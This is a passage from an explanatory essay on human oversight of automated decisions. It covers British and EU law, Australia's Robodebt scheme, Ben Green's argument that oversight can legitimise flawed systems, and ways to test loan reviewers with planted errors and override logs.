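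Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person is meaningfully involved, and rubber-stamping is not enough. But the Act also lets organisations automate most decisions with important effects, provided they inform people, hear their objections and offer human review on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In Britain, a person is therefore more likely to consider a refused applicant's case after the decision than before it. Green criticises this arrangement because it relies on people the decision has already harmed to challenge it, and many of them do not know they can ask for a review or cannot wait for one.

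Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The Act also names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

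The experiments with warnings found that being aware of a bias does not ensure that people resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and so deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The officer's eighty files are part of that context, which her bank controls. Enforcement is also a problem because nobody has a clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system well enough, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that rules for AI agents list what overseers should do but barely address whether a person can manage it at every decision.

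These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for uses such as credit scoring in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a lending agent in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years.

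The same amendment relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is one of the best-documented failures of automated government. The software was simple and did not use machine learning. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare department with what employers had reported to the tax office, then looked for overpayments.

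The flaw was in how the system calculated income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax data often gave only a total for the year, which the system spread evenly unless the person supplied other evidence. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would divide her total of A$26,000 by 26 and count her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It would then demand that she repay some of her benefits.

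Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, handling about 20,000 cases a year, and could ask employers for payslips. At its height the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week, which was possible because the recipients had to do the investigating. Some had to find payslips that were several years old.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement for the victims in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission, an independent public inquiry, reported in 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would require a change in the law. The proposal sent to ministers the following year said no change was necessary.

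People were involved at every stage except the one that created a debt. Ministers and senior officials approved the scheme, and staff answered calls from people who disputed their letters. Members of an independent tribunal could cancel a debt if its recipient appealed, and from 2017 some of them ruled that averaging alone could not prove that anyone owed money. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The government kept using the method and did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have affected everybody. It gave up averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

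Matthias's gap does not excuse anyone here, because people wrote the rule, could work out its effects in advance and had legal advice against it. Responsibility rests with those who adopted the scheme and kept it going. Robodebt also shows that human review can be limited even when reviewers are attentive. The tribunal members had the time, knowledge and power to reach the right answer, but their power covered only the case in front of them.

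### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

Green thinks that requiring human oversight can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. When critics say that a system is inaccurate or unfair, an agency can reply that a person has the last word, and use the system anyway. If the system then harms someone, the agency can blame the person overseeing it. Austria's employment service gave critics this kind of reply about an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. It had praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when criticised, it called the algorithm merely a second opinion.

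Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief said the technology had not failed, although he had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators were careless, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

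Green finds the same reasoning in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, the court still has to decide whether the score is accurate and fair enough to do so.

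Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a machine as a sign of rubber-stamping, but judging reviewers this way can also make decisions worse. Suppose a regulator expects the loan officer to overrule at least 10% of an agent's decisions, and the agent is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 applications, the agent makes ten mistakes. Even if she finds all ten, she has to overturn 90 sound decisions to reach the target, and accuracy falls from 99% to 91%.

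Green proposes to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to publish a report arguing that the algorithm suits the task and is trustworthy enough for what is at stake. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, the report would have to include evidence that the oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after a public discussion and a council vote.

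This would probably have stopped Robodebt. The officials who kept a legal warning from ministers might also have tried to keep it out of a public report, but outside lawyers could have spotted the flaw as soon as they read how the system calculated debts.

The proposal is less convincing about what to do when the evidence is missing. Green would then leave the decision to people, without requiring proof that they decide well. The bail studies suggest that they may not. An agency's report should therefore measure its existing staff by the same standard as the algorithm, or the public may reject a flawed system in favour of a worse one. Green also argues that even effective oversight would do harm by making unjust systems, such as police facial recognition, harder to oppose. This is persuasive only for systems that a government should ban anyway, and opponents of those can argue for the ban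 directly. For a lending system that is useful but imperfect, oversight that catches more mistakes is an improvement.

### Testing whether oversight works

Green recommends testing oversight before anyone depends on it. Researchers would first watch ordinary people use the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then repeat the experiment with the professionals who will use it. A bank could do this with old loan files. It should also multiply the number of files by the time a proper check takes. Eighty files a day at half an hour each require five officers, so a bank that assigns only one can't have them all checked properly.

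Once the system is running, planted errors can keep the officer alert and measure how well she reviews. The bank needs a fair number of them for a precise estimate. If she catches 30 out of 100, her true rate is probably between 21% and 40%, but if she catches 6 out of 20, it could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, because a bank could get an excellent result by planting obvious ones. The bank must also count how many sound decisions she overturns, since an officer who refused every loan would catch every bad one. It must correct the planted errors before they affect a customer.

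The bank should log each override, the reason for it, and how the loan turned out. Green suggests using such logs to check whether officials overrule the machine more often for one racial group than another. The bank should also log what happens after the loan officer overrides the machine, because her right to say no means little if managers reverse most of her refusals or she loses a bonus for working slowly. An override log cannot include the mistakes she never noticed, so someone else has to re-examine a random sample of the files she approved.

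The time she spends on each file is easy to measure but can be misleading. If the typical file is open for forty seconds, nobody has reviewed the accounts. But a file that is open for half an hour doesn't prove that she reviewed them, because she may have been away from her desk.

Such tests would matter more if failing them had legal consequences. If a bank's officers missed nearly all the planted errors, a regulator could treat the bank's decisions as automated under the law. The bank would then have to meet the stricter conditions of Article 22 or give its officers enough time to review decisions properly. Lawmakers would still have to set the pass mark, which should be higher for decisions about someone's home than for decisions about a credit card limit.

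International political debate has not reached this level of detail. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, among other things.

The principle does not specify which humans should have control, over which decisions, or how anyone would check. It could mean that a person approves each action, or that a government can switch a system off. The difference is greatest when a decision must be made quickly. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he had never heard anyone argue for letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or against letting it intercept incoming missiles. He described a large grey area in between, such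 as shooting down an approaching plane when there is no time to ask a person. Lending is also in a grey area, but for a different reason. A bank could claim that humans control its loans because an officer signs eighty files a day, and the principle alone would not disprove that claim.
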